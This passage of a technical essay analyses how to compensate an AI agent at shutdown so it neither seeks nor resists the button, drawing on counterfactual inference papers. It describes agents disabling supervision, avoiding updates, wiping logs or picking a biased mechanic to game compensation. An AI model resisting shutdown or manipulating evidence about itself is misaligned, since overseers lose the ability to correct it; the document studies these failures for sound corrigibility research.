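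Since the legitimate tile sent a signal only 90 per cent of the time, the transformed agent accepted nearly every shutdown it received. It also reached the goal whenever the legitimate tile was inactive, so it had learned to deal with the other tile.

The agents that could not reject updates found other ways to avoid them. When only the legitimate tile was active, they disabled it in 80 per cent of runs. In the densest fruit environment, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for agents with the original goal, and lost about a third of the ripe fruit as a result of their avoidance. A large reward for being updated worked fairly well when fruit was plentiful, but those agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one. The transformed agents received a bonus of 8 in the shutdown experiment, compared with a reward of 32, and a bonus of 2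 in the fruit experiment, compared with a reward of 1. These bonuses are substantial, although in theory any bonus above zero is enough.

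## Compensation computed separately for each run

A designer who calculates the compensation separately for each run no longer has to predict the average among pressed cases for every policy. For a run with noise u, the compensation is

C(u) = Y_0(u) − Y_1(u),

which is exactly what the press cost the agent in that run.

### Inferring the noise and replaying the run

In 20 per cent of runs, the machine develops a fault that the operator can hear but the logs don't show. Suppose a mechanic now opens the machine after every shutdown and finds out whether it had the fault. The mechanic's report determines the value of the noise variable, so Pearl's three steps are easy to carry out. Replaying the run with the same noise value and the button set to 0 gives 10 if the machine had no fault and 0 if it did.

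Shutting down earned the agent 2, so the compensation is 8 if the machine was sound and −2 if it was faulty. In a run with a press, the total is

T = Y_1(u) + (Y_0(u) − Y_1(u)) = Y_0(u),

and in a run without one the agent receives Y_0(u) anyway. The overpayment is zero in every single run, so no policy can change its average. The agent's expected total is therefore 8 however the operator behaves:

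| When the operator presses | C = 6 | C = −2 | C(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly when there is a fault | 9.6 | 8 | 8 |
| At random, in 20% of runs | 8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Exactly when there is no fault | 6.4 | 0 | 8 |

Indifference does not require this much. If the operator presses at random, a compensation of 6 also gives an average of 8, but the agent then gets a total of 8 in every run with a press. Without the press, each of those runs would have been worth either 10 or 0, and C(u) gives the agent whichever of the two it would have been.

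The record of a run often doesn't determine the noise completely. The calculation then has to average over every value of u that fits the record, and T matches Y_0 only on average over runs with the same record. Suppose there is no mechanic, and the operator presses in 90 per cent of faulty runs and 5 per cent of sound ones. The press is then the only evidence of a fault. It raises the probability of one from 0.2 to 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82, so carrying on would have been worth 1.82 on average and the compensation is −0.18. This is the average over that operator's pressed runs, and computing it takes no special formula. But the causal model has to include the operator's reaction to the fault. Otherwise the press doesn't change the probability of a fault, and the compensation is 6 again.

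### Two mechanisms that no data can tell apart

The fault, like the hail, is there before anyone presses the button. For chance events after the press, the designer has to choose a causal mechanism, and the choice can change the answer completely. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with an example that compares two actions, here a press and no press, in a system that ends up in one of four states.

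| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after a press | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability without a press | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simple mechanism with these probabilities draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into four segments, one for each state, with lengths equal to the states' probabilities. The system enters the state whose segment contains u. One version of the mechanism orders the segments 1, 2, 3, 4, and another orders them 1, 2, 4, 3.

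If someone presses the button and the system enters state 2, u must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, because state 2 occupies that interval after a press in both versions. Without the press, u would have the same value, but state 1 would have no interval and state 2 would run from 0 to 0.25. The system would certainly have entered state 3 in the first version, where state 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.5, and state 4 in the second, where state 4 runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

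Oberst and Sontag point out that data can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because every order gives the same probabilities under every intervention. They find the first answer counterintuitive, because removing the press makes state 3 less likely without changing the probability of state 2. They exclude it with an extra assumption called counterfactual stability, which data can't test either.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, describes what it would take to tell such mechanisms apart. In an example similar to the earlier one with two coins, each of two actions has its own coin in one environment, while a single coin decides the results of both in another. An agent that acts once per run sees the same frequencies in both environments. If two agents could choose different actions in the same run, with the same chance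 events, they could notice that some pairs of outcomes never occur together in the single-coin environment. Doing this for a shutdown button would require running the same afternoon twice, with the same chance events each time.

Armstrong also proves that, for any fixed number of steps, an environment with chance events can be rewritten as a deterministic one whose hidden starting state contains all the randomness. So a noise variable u always exists. But Armstrong's general construction draws the result of each action independently, which is itself a choice of coupling.

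To see how these choices affect the compensation, suppose that shutting down is always worth 0 and that, without a press, state 2 is worth 0, state 3 is worth 10 and state 4 is worth 4.

| State after the press | Probability | C, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | C, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | C, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
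| Average | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

(The 9 is itself an average. After state 3, the second order leaves a probability of 5/6 that the system would have entered state 3 without the press and 1/6 that it would have entered state 4.)

Other mechanisms with the same probabilities would allow any compensation from 0 to 10 after state 2. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible mechanism allows. A designer can infer less about a single run from the data when the environment is more random. In a simulated grid world where movement is fairly predictable, the two probabilities were 0.10 apart on average. In a less predictable version, they were 0.65 apart, and adding counterfactual stability and a second assumption reduced this only to 0.55.

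### What averaging over runs recovers

All three columns of compensations have the same average, 4.5, which is also the value of E[Y_0] when someone holds the button unpressed: 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 4. Oberst and Sontag's Lemma 1 shows that this is no coincidence. It concerns recorded runs under one policy and asks how well another policy would have done. If one infers the noise of each recorded run, replays the run under the new policy and averages the results, the answer is the new policy's expected reward. The proof is short:

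1. A policy can't affect the noise, so the noise has the same distribution under every policy.
2. Inferring the noise from a record sorts the possible values of u by the record they produce. Averaging over all the records, each weighted by its probability, puts the original distribution back together.
3. The average of the replays is therefore the average of the new policy's reward over the original distribution of the noise, which is its expected reward.

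None of these steps uses the coupling, so the lemma holds for any mechanism with the right rung-two probabilities.

The runs recorded for the compensation are those with a press. If the press is independent of the remaining noise once h is fixed, the average of C(u) over these runs is the C(h) derived earlier. An agent that maximises an expectation responds only to this average, so it would behave the same way under any of the three columns, or if it received 4.5 after every press.

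This changes if the press has a hidden cause. Suppose the operator senses u and presses exactly when it lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The compensation after every press would then be 10 under the first order and 4 under the second, so the choice of mechanism would matter. Experimenters can find out which order is right by blocking some of the operator's presses at random. The blocked runs will average 10 if the first order is right and 4 if the second is. A mechanism that agrees with these experiments gives the right incentives, even if it pairs Y_0 with Y_1 wrongly.

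Knowing a policy's average value can still leave the value of a single run very uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) bounds what each of 100 recorded runs from the more predictable grid world would have earned under the best policy. The true expected value of that policy is 333. Across the runs, the lowest value that any compatible mechanism allowed averaged 249 and the highest averaged 387. When the transition probabilities were estimated from 10,000 runs, the range widened to 183 to 398, and with a million runs it narrowed to 241 to 389. More data removes the statistical error, but it can't make the range narrower than the one computed from the true probabilities.

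By Lemma 1, every compatible mechanism averages 333 over many runs, so no single mechanism could average 249. The lower figure comes from choosing the worst mechanism separately for each run, which makes such bounds a poor basis for a compensation. If the grid-world figures were values of Y_0, a cautious designer who always set the compensation to the lowest possible amount would undercompensate the agent by 84 per press on average, and the agent would have a reason to guard its button.

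So for this kind of agent, C(u) creates no incentive that a correct average wouldn't also create. It does, however, make use of evidence that arrives after the press, such as the mechanic's report. The noise in recorded runs can also be more realistic than the noise a model generates. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a puzzle in which a player pushes three boxes onto targets in a 10-by-10 grid. At every step, each tile has a 90 per cent chance of looking empty whatever it contains. The paper compared two ways of predicting how well a policy would do: generating new puzzles with a model, and inferring the puzzles behind recorded games and replaying the policy on those. The generated puzzles were often impossible to solve, so the predictions were poor. The predictions from inferred puzzles were accurate when the inference used all 50 steps of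 each game. However, the replays used the true rules of movement, and the inference model had been trained with access to the full puzzles.

Buesing and colleagues also prove that one can infer some of the noise and draw the rest afresh without biasing the average. A designer could take the fault from the mechanic's report and draw the weather at random, provided that the weather did not affect the press.

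### A compensation that cancels the reason to shut down

C(u) subtracts the U_S that the agent actually achieves, so after the press it cancels any difference in U_S between the agent's actions. Suppose the machine is sound, so that carrying on would have been worth 10. If the agent shuts down properly, it gets a U_S of 2 and a compensation of 8. If it ignores the press and keeps running, it gets a U_S of, say, −50 and a compensation of 60. The total is 10 either way, so the agent has no reason to shut down, and the first of the five requirements fails.

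The 2015 formula doesn't have this fault, because it depends only on what the agent did before the press. The same remedy works here. At the moment of the press, the designer calculates the U_S that the agent can expect from then on, V = E[Y_1 | h, B = 1], and subtracts this fixed number in place of the U_S that the agent goes on to achieve. The total in a run with a press becomes

T = Y_1 + Y_0(u) − V = Y_0(u) + (Y_1 − V).

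After the press, V is fixed, so the agent gets the highest total by making Y_1 as large as possible. In the example, where V is 2, shutting down properly still gives 2 + 10 − 2 = 10, while ignoring the press gives −50 + 10 − 2 = −42. Before the press, the agent expects Y_1 − V to be zero on average, so its expected total is still E[Y_0] and it has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

With the repair, the equality no longer holds in every run. If shutting down turns out to be worth 4 or 0 with equal probability, V is 2 and the total is 2 above or 2 below Y_0(u). This makes no difference to an agent that maximises an expectation, but it might matter to other agents.

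A designer who wants to keep the exact equality could choose a shutdown plan in advance, replay it with the noise of the actual run and subtract the result. An agent that followed the plan would receive exactly Y_0(u), and one that did worse would lose the difference. But if the agent's own way of shutting down is worth 1 more than the plan, every press gives it an extra 1, so it has an incentive to be switched off. The plan therefore has to be the one the real agent would follow, just as Holtman had to calculate both terms of the compensation for the agent that actually exists. This version also needs the coupling, because it compares two ways of shutting down under the same noise.

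### Whether the agent can influence the inferred noise

Even with V fixed, the compensation still depends on the estimate of Y_0(u), which uses evidence that keeps coming in after the press and that the agent may be able to affect. Suppose the operator presses at random and the mechanic has to rely on an internal log, which the agent could wipe before shutting down. If the mechanic reads the log, the estimate of Y_0 is 10 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 8. If the agent has wiped the log without looking at it, the best estimate is also 8, so the agent gains nothing on average by wiping it.

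The same holds for any evidence, because the average of an estimate over everything one might still learn is the estimate one has now:

E[ E[Y_0 | full record] | h, B = 1 ] = E[Y_0 | h, B = 1].

The right-hand side was settled at the press, so no later action can raise the average of the left-hand side. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this property in a reward that depends on what people would have done under a default policy. They infer the hidden starting state from the history, replay the default policy from there, and prove that the agent can't change the expected result.

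Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process unriggable if no policy can change its expected result, and uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the environment. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the answer. If the parents always agree, asking uncovers a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the probability of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the choice of parent can still change the answer. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent determines the career, so the process is riggable.

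Being unriggable isn't always enough to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The compensation avoids this problem because the inferred Y_0 is only a number added to the agent's total. It doesn't change what the agent tries to achieve afterwards, so it is enough that the agent can't change the average of Y_0.

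All of this assumes that whoever calculates the compensation interprets the evidence correctly. Suppose the agent reads the log first and wipes it only if it shows a fault. A designer who thinks a missing log is no evidence about the machine's condition will estimate Y_0 at 10 for every sound machine and 8 for every faulty one, which averages 9.6 instead of 8. The agent is again managing the news, this time through the evidence. A designer who knew the agent's habit would treat a missing log as proof of a fault. Similarly, suppose the agent can choose between two mechanics and the designer's model treats both as accurate. If one of them always reports a sound machine, the agent will call that one and collect 10.

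In both cases, the agent can predict the designer's mistake. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend calculating the compensation with the agent's own model of the world wherever that model differs from the truth. The compensation may then be wrong, but the agent doesn't expect to gain from the error. This requires the designer to read the agent's model and track how it changes as the agent learns.

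A simulation of sepsis treatment by Oberst and Sontag shows how far a wrong model can mislead. They scored a discharge as 1 and a death as −1, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned both a model and a treatment policy from 1,000 simulated patients. Over 100 repetitions, the model predicted an average result of 0.81 for the policy, which actually achieved −0.27. Replaying the recorded patients gave similarly optimistic results in the case they examined in detail. About a tenth of the patients had died but, according to the replays, would probably have lived. One of them had dangerously low glucose, but all five replays ended in discharge because the model had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops once their visible vital signs are normal.

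Buesing and colleagues warn of a related error, in which poor inference attributes a bad outcome to the agent's actions when the environment caused it. The alternatives then look better than they were. With a shutdown button, the error would be to attribute a bad outcome after shutdown to the button press. The estimate of Y_0 would then be too high, and an agent that knew this would want the button pressed.

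The designer can rule out later influence by closing the record at the moment of the press. The estimate is then E[Y_0 | h, B = 1], which the agent's later actions can't change. But this excludes the mechanic's report, and the designer again has to predict how the operator's presses depend on the fault under each policy. A compromise is to admit later evidence only if the agent can't tamper with it, such as data from a sealed recorder inside the machine.

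## When the pairing of noise changes what the agent wants

C(u) has the same average under every causal mechanism with the right probabilities, because it is simply the difference between Y_0 and Y_1. A small change to the formula can remove this property. A designer might make such a change to avoid negative compensation, which penalizes the agent whenever shutting down turns out better than carrying on would have.

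### Compensation that cannot go below zero

Suppose Y_0 and Y_1 are each 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the press is independent of the noise. The designer doesn't let the compensation go below zero, so the agent receives max(0, Y_0(u) − Y_1(u)). This makes up the difference if shutting down goes worse than carrying on would have, and lets the agent keep the gain if it goes better. The agent's total after a press is therefore the larger of Y_0(u) and Y_1(u).

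| Noise in the two branches | Chance that Y_0 and Y_1 differ | Average total without a press | Average total after a press | Gain from a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Opposite | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Experiments that set the button give the same results in all three cases. But with identical noise, the agent doesn't care whether the button is pressed, while with opposite noise it would give up almost 5 to guarantee a press.

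The problem disappears if the designer takes the averages before applying the cut-off. E[Y_0 | h] − E[Y_1 | h] is 0 in every row, so the compensation is 0 and the agent gains nothing from a press. The cut-off can still let the agent gain from a press in other cases. If Y_1 averaged 7, the right compensation would be −2, but the cut-off would raise it to 0 and the agent would gain 2. That gain would be the same under every pairing, and the designer could calculate it from the two averages.

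### When the pairing drops out

As with the earlier coins, a single number fixes the pairing: t, the probability that both outcomes are 10 (and also that both are 0). Any function g of the two outcomes has the average

t × (g(10, 10) + g(0, 0)) + (1/2 − t) × (g(10, 0) + g(0, 10)).

This is independent of t exactly when g(10, 10) + g(0, 0) = g(10, 0) + g(0, 10). The plain difference Y_0 − Y_1 satisfies this condition because both sides are 0. The gain from the cut-off compensation, max(0, Y_1 − Y_0), does not, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 10.

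g passes exactly when it is additive, meaning that it is a function of Y_0 alone plus a function of Y_1 alone. Every linear function of the pair is additive, and so are some nonlinear ones, such as Y_0² − √Y_1, whose average splits into one term for each branch. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove this for any finite number of decisions and outcomes. They show that experiments determine how much better one policy is than another if and only if the loss is additive in the outcomes of all the available decisions, apart from a term that is the same whichever decision someone takes.

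That extra term can contain any interaction between the outcomes, and it explains why ordinary regret is harmless. The regret of a decision is the best available outcome minus the outcome obtained. With the two coins, the expected regret is 0, 2.5 or 5, depending on the pairing. But it is the same whether or not the agent presses, because the best available outcome doesn't depend on the choice. So an agent that minimises expected regret makes the same choice between the two settings as one that maximises the average outcome. The term cancels only if the agent's options don't change the pairing. If a regret-minimising agent could choose between plans with different pairings, it would prefer one in which the two branches succeed and fail together.

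Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, derive additivity from a condition on preferences. They consider agents that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and care about what would have happened as well as what did. Such an agent has an additive utility function exactly when it is indifferent to how the outcomes of different decisions correlate.

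With two decisions, an additive objective always gives the same ranking as one that depends only on the actual outcome, but with three it can express more. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision, and may also regret detaining someone who would have committed none after release. Each regret involves one unchosen option, so the two add up and experiments can determine their averages. By contrast, a special penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on two outcomes at once.

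### Average scores and win rates

The same rule applies to comparisons between language models, where the experimenter controls the noise. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token drawn at random from a probability distribution the model computes. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran several models on the same random numbers, so that two models with the same distribution at some step would produce the same token.

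On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, sharing the noise leaves the average difference between two models' scores unchanged. It only reduces the number of samples needed, by up to 75 per cent. A win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer, is not additive and does change. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, and two models give the good answer with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5. With separate noise, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the comparisons and the stronger one 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With shared noise, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 0.1. (This assumes a sampling method with the counterfactual stability that Oberst and Sontag proposed.)

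The stronger model leads by 0.1 in both cases, so the order of two models stays the same. With three models and two prompts it can change, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues show:

| | Good answers, first prompt | Good answers, second prompt | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 0.162 | 0.030 |

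Model 3 ranks first and Model 1 last when the noise is separate, but Model 1 ranks first when the noise is shared, which here agrees with the average share of good answers. The order can change because a win rate counts wins and ignores losses. With only two grades of answer, wins minus losses equals the difference between the two models' average scores, so a ranking based on it would not depend on the pairing.

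Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared six versions of Meta's Llama models on 500 questions from a public chatbot site, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, the largest model and a compressed copy of it tied for first. With shared noise, the original ranked first alone, with an average win rate of 0.367 against 0.356.

### An agent that dislikes risk

A non-linear objective can also give the agent a reason to seek or prevent the press without any comparison between branches. Suppose the agent maximises the average of √T instead of the average of T. Carrying on yields 0 or 10 with equal probability, shutting down always yields 0, and the designer adds the correct average compensation of 5. The average of √T is 0.5 × √10, or 1.58, without a press and √5, or 2.24, after one. The agent therefore seeks the press, because it replaces a gamble with a certain 5. It would do so for any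 compensation above 2.5, since √2.5 is also 1.58. An agent that maximised the average of T² would prefer the gamble, by 50 to 25, and would try to prevent the press.

The pairing doesn't matter here, because Y_1 is always 0. The agent cares about the spread of its total, so the designer can solve the problem by reproducing it. After a press, the designer tosses a new coin and sets the compensation to 0 or 10 according to the result. The total T then has the same distribution with or without a press, so the average of √T is 1.58 either way. The designer needs to know only the distribution of Y_0, not what the actual run would have yielded without the press.

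The solution is less neat if the result of shutting down varies. Suppose carrying on yields 4 or 16 and shutting down yields 0 or 6, each with equal probability. Without a press, the average of √T is 3. As before, the designer subtracts the fixed average V = 3 instead of the Y_1 the agent achieves, so the variation in Y_1 stays in the total.

| What the designer pays after a press | Average of √T after a press | What the agent does |
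|---|---|---|
| A new draw of Y_0, minus 3 | 2.90 | avoids the press |
| This run's Y_0(u), minus 3, if both branches do well together | 2.68 | avoids the press |
| This run's Y_0(u), minus 3, if one does well when the other does badly | 3.13 | seeks the press |

A risk-averse agent's preferences can depend on how noise is paired across the two branches when both are uncertain and the compensation uses the noise from the actual run. Drawing new noise for the compensation at least makes the agent's behaviour predictable from the branches' separate distributions.

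None of this happens if U_N and U_S are utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive and continuous, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses the preference between them. It then assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These numbers already include the agent's attitude to risk. If two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 10, an outcome with a utility of 5 is by definition as good to the agent as an even chance of the two.

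A utility function is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, so taking its square root produces a different utility function. An agent that maximises the average of √T has √T as its utility, and a designer who sets its compensation at 5 has used the wrong scale. On the right scale, carrying on is worth 1.58, and a compensation of 2.5 matches it, since √2.5 ≈ 1.58. If U_N counted cars or pounds, a designer could easily make this mistake by assuming that the agent valued each additional one equally.

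Thornley's shutdown theorem, as Thorstad presents it, uses conditions on lotteries and doesn't assign utilities. Under one condition, monotonicity, a higher chance of the preferred lottery is better. The agent that likes insurance prefers the sure 5 that follows a press, so it tries to make a press more likely. Under another condition, an agent that is indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent to moving probability between them. With a newly drawn payment and a constant Y_1, the prospects with and without a press are the same lottery, so the agent has no reason to change the chance of a press, whatever its attitude to risk.

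The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the resulting lotteries and not about whether it tried to manipulate the button. Thorstad doubts this for agents that care about human wishes. A dog may want to eat what it has found on a walk and still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent may prefer carrying on to shutting down but dislike a history in which it ignores a request. A request is also evidence that carrying on could end badly, which may change the agent's estimate of Y_0.

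A further condition is that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. An agent that judges an outcome by what it passed up can violate this condition.

### Regret that grows faster than the loss

Koch and colleagues use a non-linear form of regret to explain a puzzle about people's choices. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so no utility function of money alone can fit both preferences.

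In the formula that Koch and colleagues take from regret theory, an option's score in each case is the money won plus 1 − e^(−λr), where r is how much more it paid than the other option would have. A shortfall lowers the score by more than an equal surplus raises it, and large shortfalls weigh very heavily. With λ at 0.003 and independent lotteries, the average scores reproduce both popular choices. But the second choice depends on the pairing:

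| How the two lotteries are related | Score of a 20% chance of $4,000 | Score of a 25% chance of $3,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | −820 | −23,664 | $4,000 |
| One draw decides both | 395 | 746 | $3,000 |

If one draw decides both lotteries, everyone who would have won the $4,000 also wins the $3,000, so an agent that chooses the smaller prize never ends up with nothing when the other lottery would have paid out. An agent with this objective would change its mind on learning how the lottery machine works, even though the odds of each lottery stay the same.

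### Harm as a comparison with another branch

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm with the same cut-off at zero. The harm an action does in a particular case is how much better some default action would have turned out, or zero if it wouldn't have turned out better. The benefit is how much worse the default would have turned out. In these terms, the compensation that can't go below zero makes up for the harm a press does to the agent and doesn't take away the benefit.

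The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. The second treatment has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, compared with 0 and 0.3 for the first. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty, λ times the harm, to make the agent prefer the first.

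This differs from aversion to risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever the investment earns. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and it cancels the investment once its aversion to risk is strong enough. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return, because its penalty excludes losses that the market would have caused anyway.

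Theorem 3 of Richens and colleagues says that maximising expected utility can't reliably prevent harm. It applies whenever the default action and some other action have overlapping results, so that the best result of each is better than the worst result of the other. The environment can then change in such a way that an agent that maximises expected utility may do needless harm, which means choosing an action when another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The proof constructs such an environment:

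1. Each action leads only to its best or its worst result, with probabilities that give both actions the same expected utility.
2. The default action does no harm, because the comparison is with itself.
3. The noise makes the results of the two actions independent. In some runs, the other action therefore has its worst result when the default would have had its best, so its expected harm is above zero.
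4. The agent sees a tie in expected utility and may choose the harmful action.

With outcomes of 0 and 10 at equal odds, the harm in step 3 is 2.5. A lemma in the same proof changes the harm without changing the odds, by adding a number φ to the probability of each matching pair of outcomes and subtracting φ from the probability of each mixed pair. Each action still yields 10 half the time, but the harm is now 10 × (1/4 − φ). It ranges from 5 when φ is −1/4 to 0 when φ is 1/4, the same figures as in the cut-off example.

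Theorem 4 uses this lemma to show that every objective that depends only on what actually happens can allow the more harmful of two actions. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, and two versions of the environment have the same outcome statistics. In one version the first action does more harm than the second, and in the other it does less. An objective based only on the statistics ranks the actions the same way in both versions, so in one of them it allows the more harmful action.

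But an agent that wants to avoid harm can't learn from outcomes which version it is in, either. It has to know the causal mechanism, and Richens and colleagues assume that it does. When the agent doesn't know the mechanism, they suggest using an upper bound on the harm. The probability that a treatment kills someone who would otherwise have lived can't exceed the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it. For both treatments above, those rates are 0.5 and 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 for each and doesn't distinguish them.

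Their application to a real drug also depends on how the noise is paired across doses. Using a model fitted to trials of aripiprazole in schizoaffective patients, they found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90 per cent and the treatment effect by only 2 per cent. Their calculation gives each patient the same leftover random variation at every dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. If the variation were drawn separately for each dose, the distribution of outcomes at each dose would be the same, but the calculated harm would be higher.

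### Should decisions depend on both branches?

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think doctors should weigh how many patients a treatment saves against how many it harms. In a trial from one of their examples, 49 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 21 per cent without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. From the trial alone, the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 21 per cent. Adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug narrows this to 0 for women and 21 per cent for men.

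Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". A doctor who considers a harm three times as bad as a benefit is good would withhold the drug from men, because 3 × 21 is more than 49. Only 21 per cent of them would then recover, instead of 49 per cent. Dawid and Senn don't see how that could be ethical. They also doubt that unobserved outcomes exist unless the world is deterministic, and that trial patients are similar enough to patients who choose for themselves to justify combining the data. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects more generally that, if the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual criteria will usually let more people die.

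For deciding whom to treat, the men's recorded choices are more useful than the share harmed. Seventy per cent of the men chose the drug and 30 per cent declined it, and 70 per cent of each group recovered. The formula derived earlier for the average among pressed cases shows that nobody in either group would have recovered with the opposite choice. A doctor who followed each man's inclination would therefore see 70 per cent recover, far more than by treating everyone or no one. As with the button, this calculation doesn't need the joint distribution of the outcomes with and without the drug.

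*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that Mueller and Pearl's comparison was unfair because only their counterfactual analysis used these records. It proves that, under their minimal assumptions and with the same data, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful. That seems the stronger position for a shutdown button too. A doctor may care about who would have lived for its own sake, but the button's designer only wants to remove a motive. A penalty for harm would make that motive depend on a pairing that experiments on the button can't reveal.

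Another dispute is whether such preferences are consistent. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which a player must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. The player scores 1 for choosing the first game if the second would have been fatal and the first isn't, and 1/2 for choosing the second if the first would have been fatal and the second isn't. If the games are independent, choosing the first scores 5/42 on average and choosing the second scores 3/42, so the player chooses the more dangerous game. This choice also depends on the pairing, because if the second game killed only people whom the first would also have killed, the average scores would be 0 and 1/84, and the player would choose the safer game.

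Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in another setting. If 83 per cent of arrestees stay out of trouble after release and 86 per cent do so under cash bail, a judge may still prefer release, because harm the state causes by intervening may matter more than a crime it fails to prevent.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments by how many patients they help and harm can lead in a circle. They rank six outcomes of latent tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and consider three hypothetical options:

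| Option | Possible outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 (probability 1/6) or 4 (5/6) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 (1/2) or 5 (1/2) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 (5/6) or 6 (1/6) | 3.5 |

At least half of all patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. These figures hold for every possible pairing, so choosing a different causal mechanism doesn't remove this cycle. An agent that maximises the average rank is indifferent between all three options.

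Koch and colleagues answer that taking weak antibiotics instead of strong ones is a different option from taking them instead of nothing. Once the description of an option includes what the patient gave up, the preferences are transitive and satisfy all the axioms of expected utility, but this doesn't protect the patient from whoever decides which two treatments to offer. The rule in Sawant and Stensrud's example is to switch whenever the new treatment would help at least as many people as it harmed. A doctor who follows it could still move a patient from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

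## When shared noise only reduces variance, and how to choose a mechanism

When the compensation is additive and the agent maximises an average, the pairing of noise can't change what the agent wants. It can still change how many simulated runs a designer needs to estimate the compensation, because

Var(Y_0 − Y_1) = Var(Y_0) + Var(Y_1) − 2Cov(Y_0, Y_1).

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The covariance is positive when the two branches tend to have above-average values in the same runs. Each branch's variance depends only on its own distribution, so the pairing affects only the covariance.

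### Fewer runs for the same answer

Suppose Y_0 and Y_1 are again 0 or 10 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 25. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimated average and the true one, is √(variance/n), where n is the number of pairs of runs.

| Noise in the two branches | Covariance | Variance of Y_0 − Y_1 | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
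| Identical | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Opposite | −25 | 100 | 400 |

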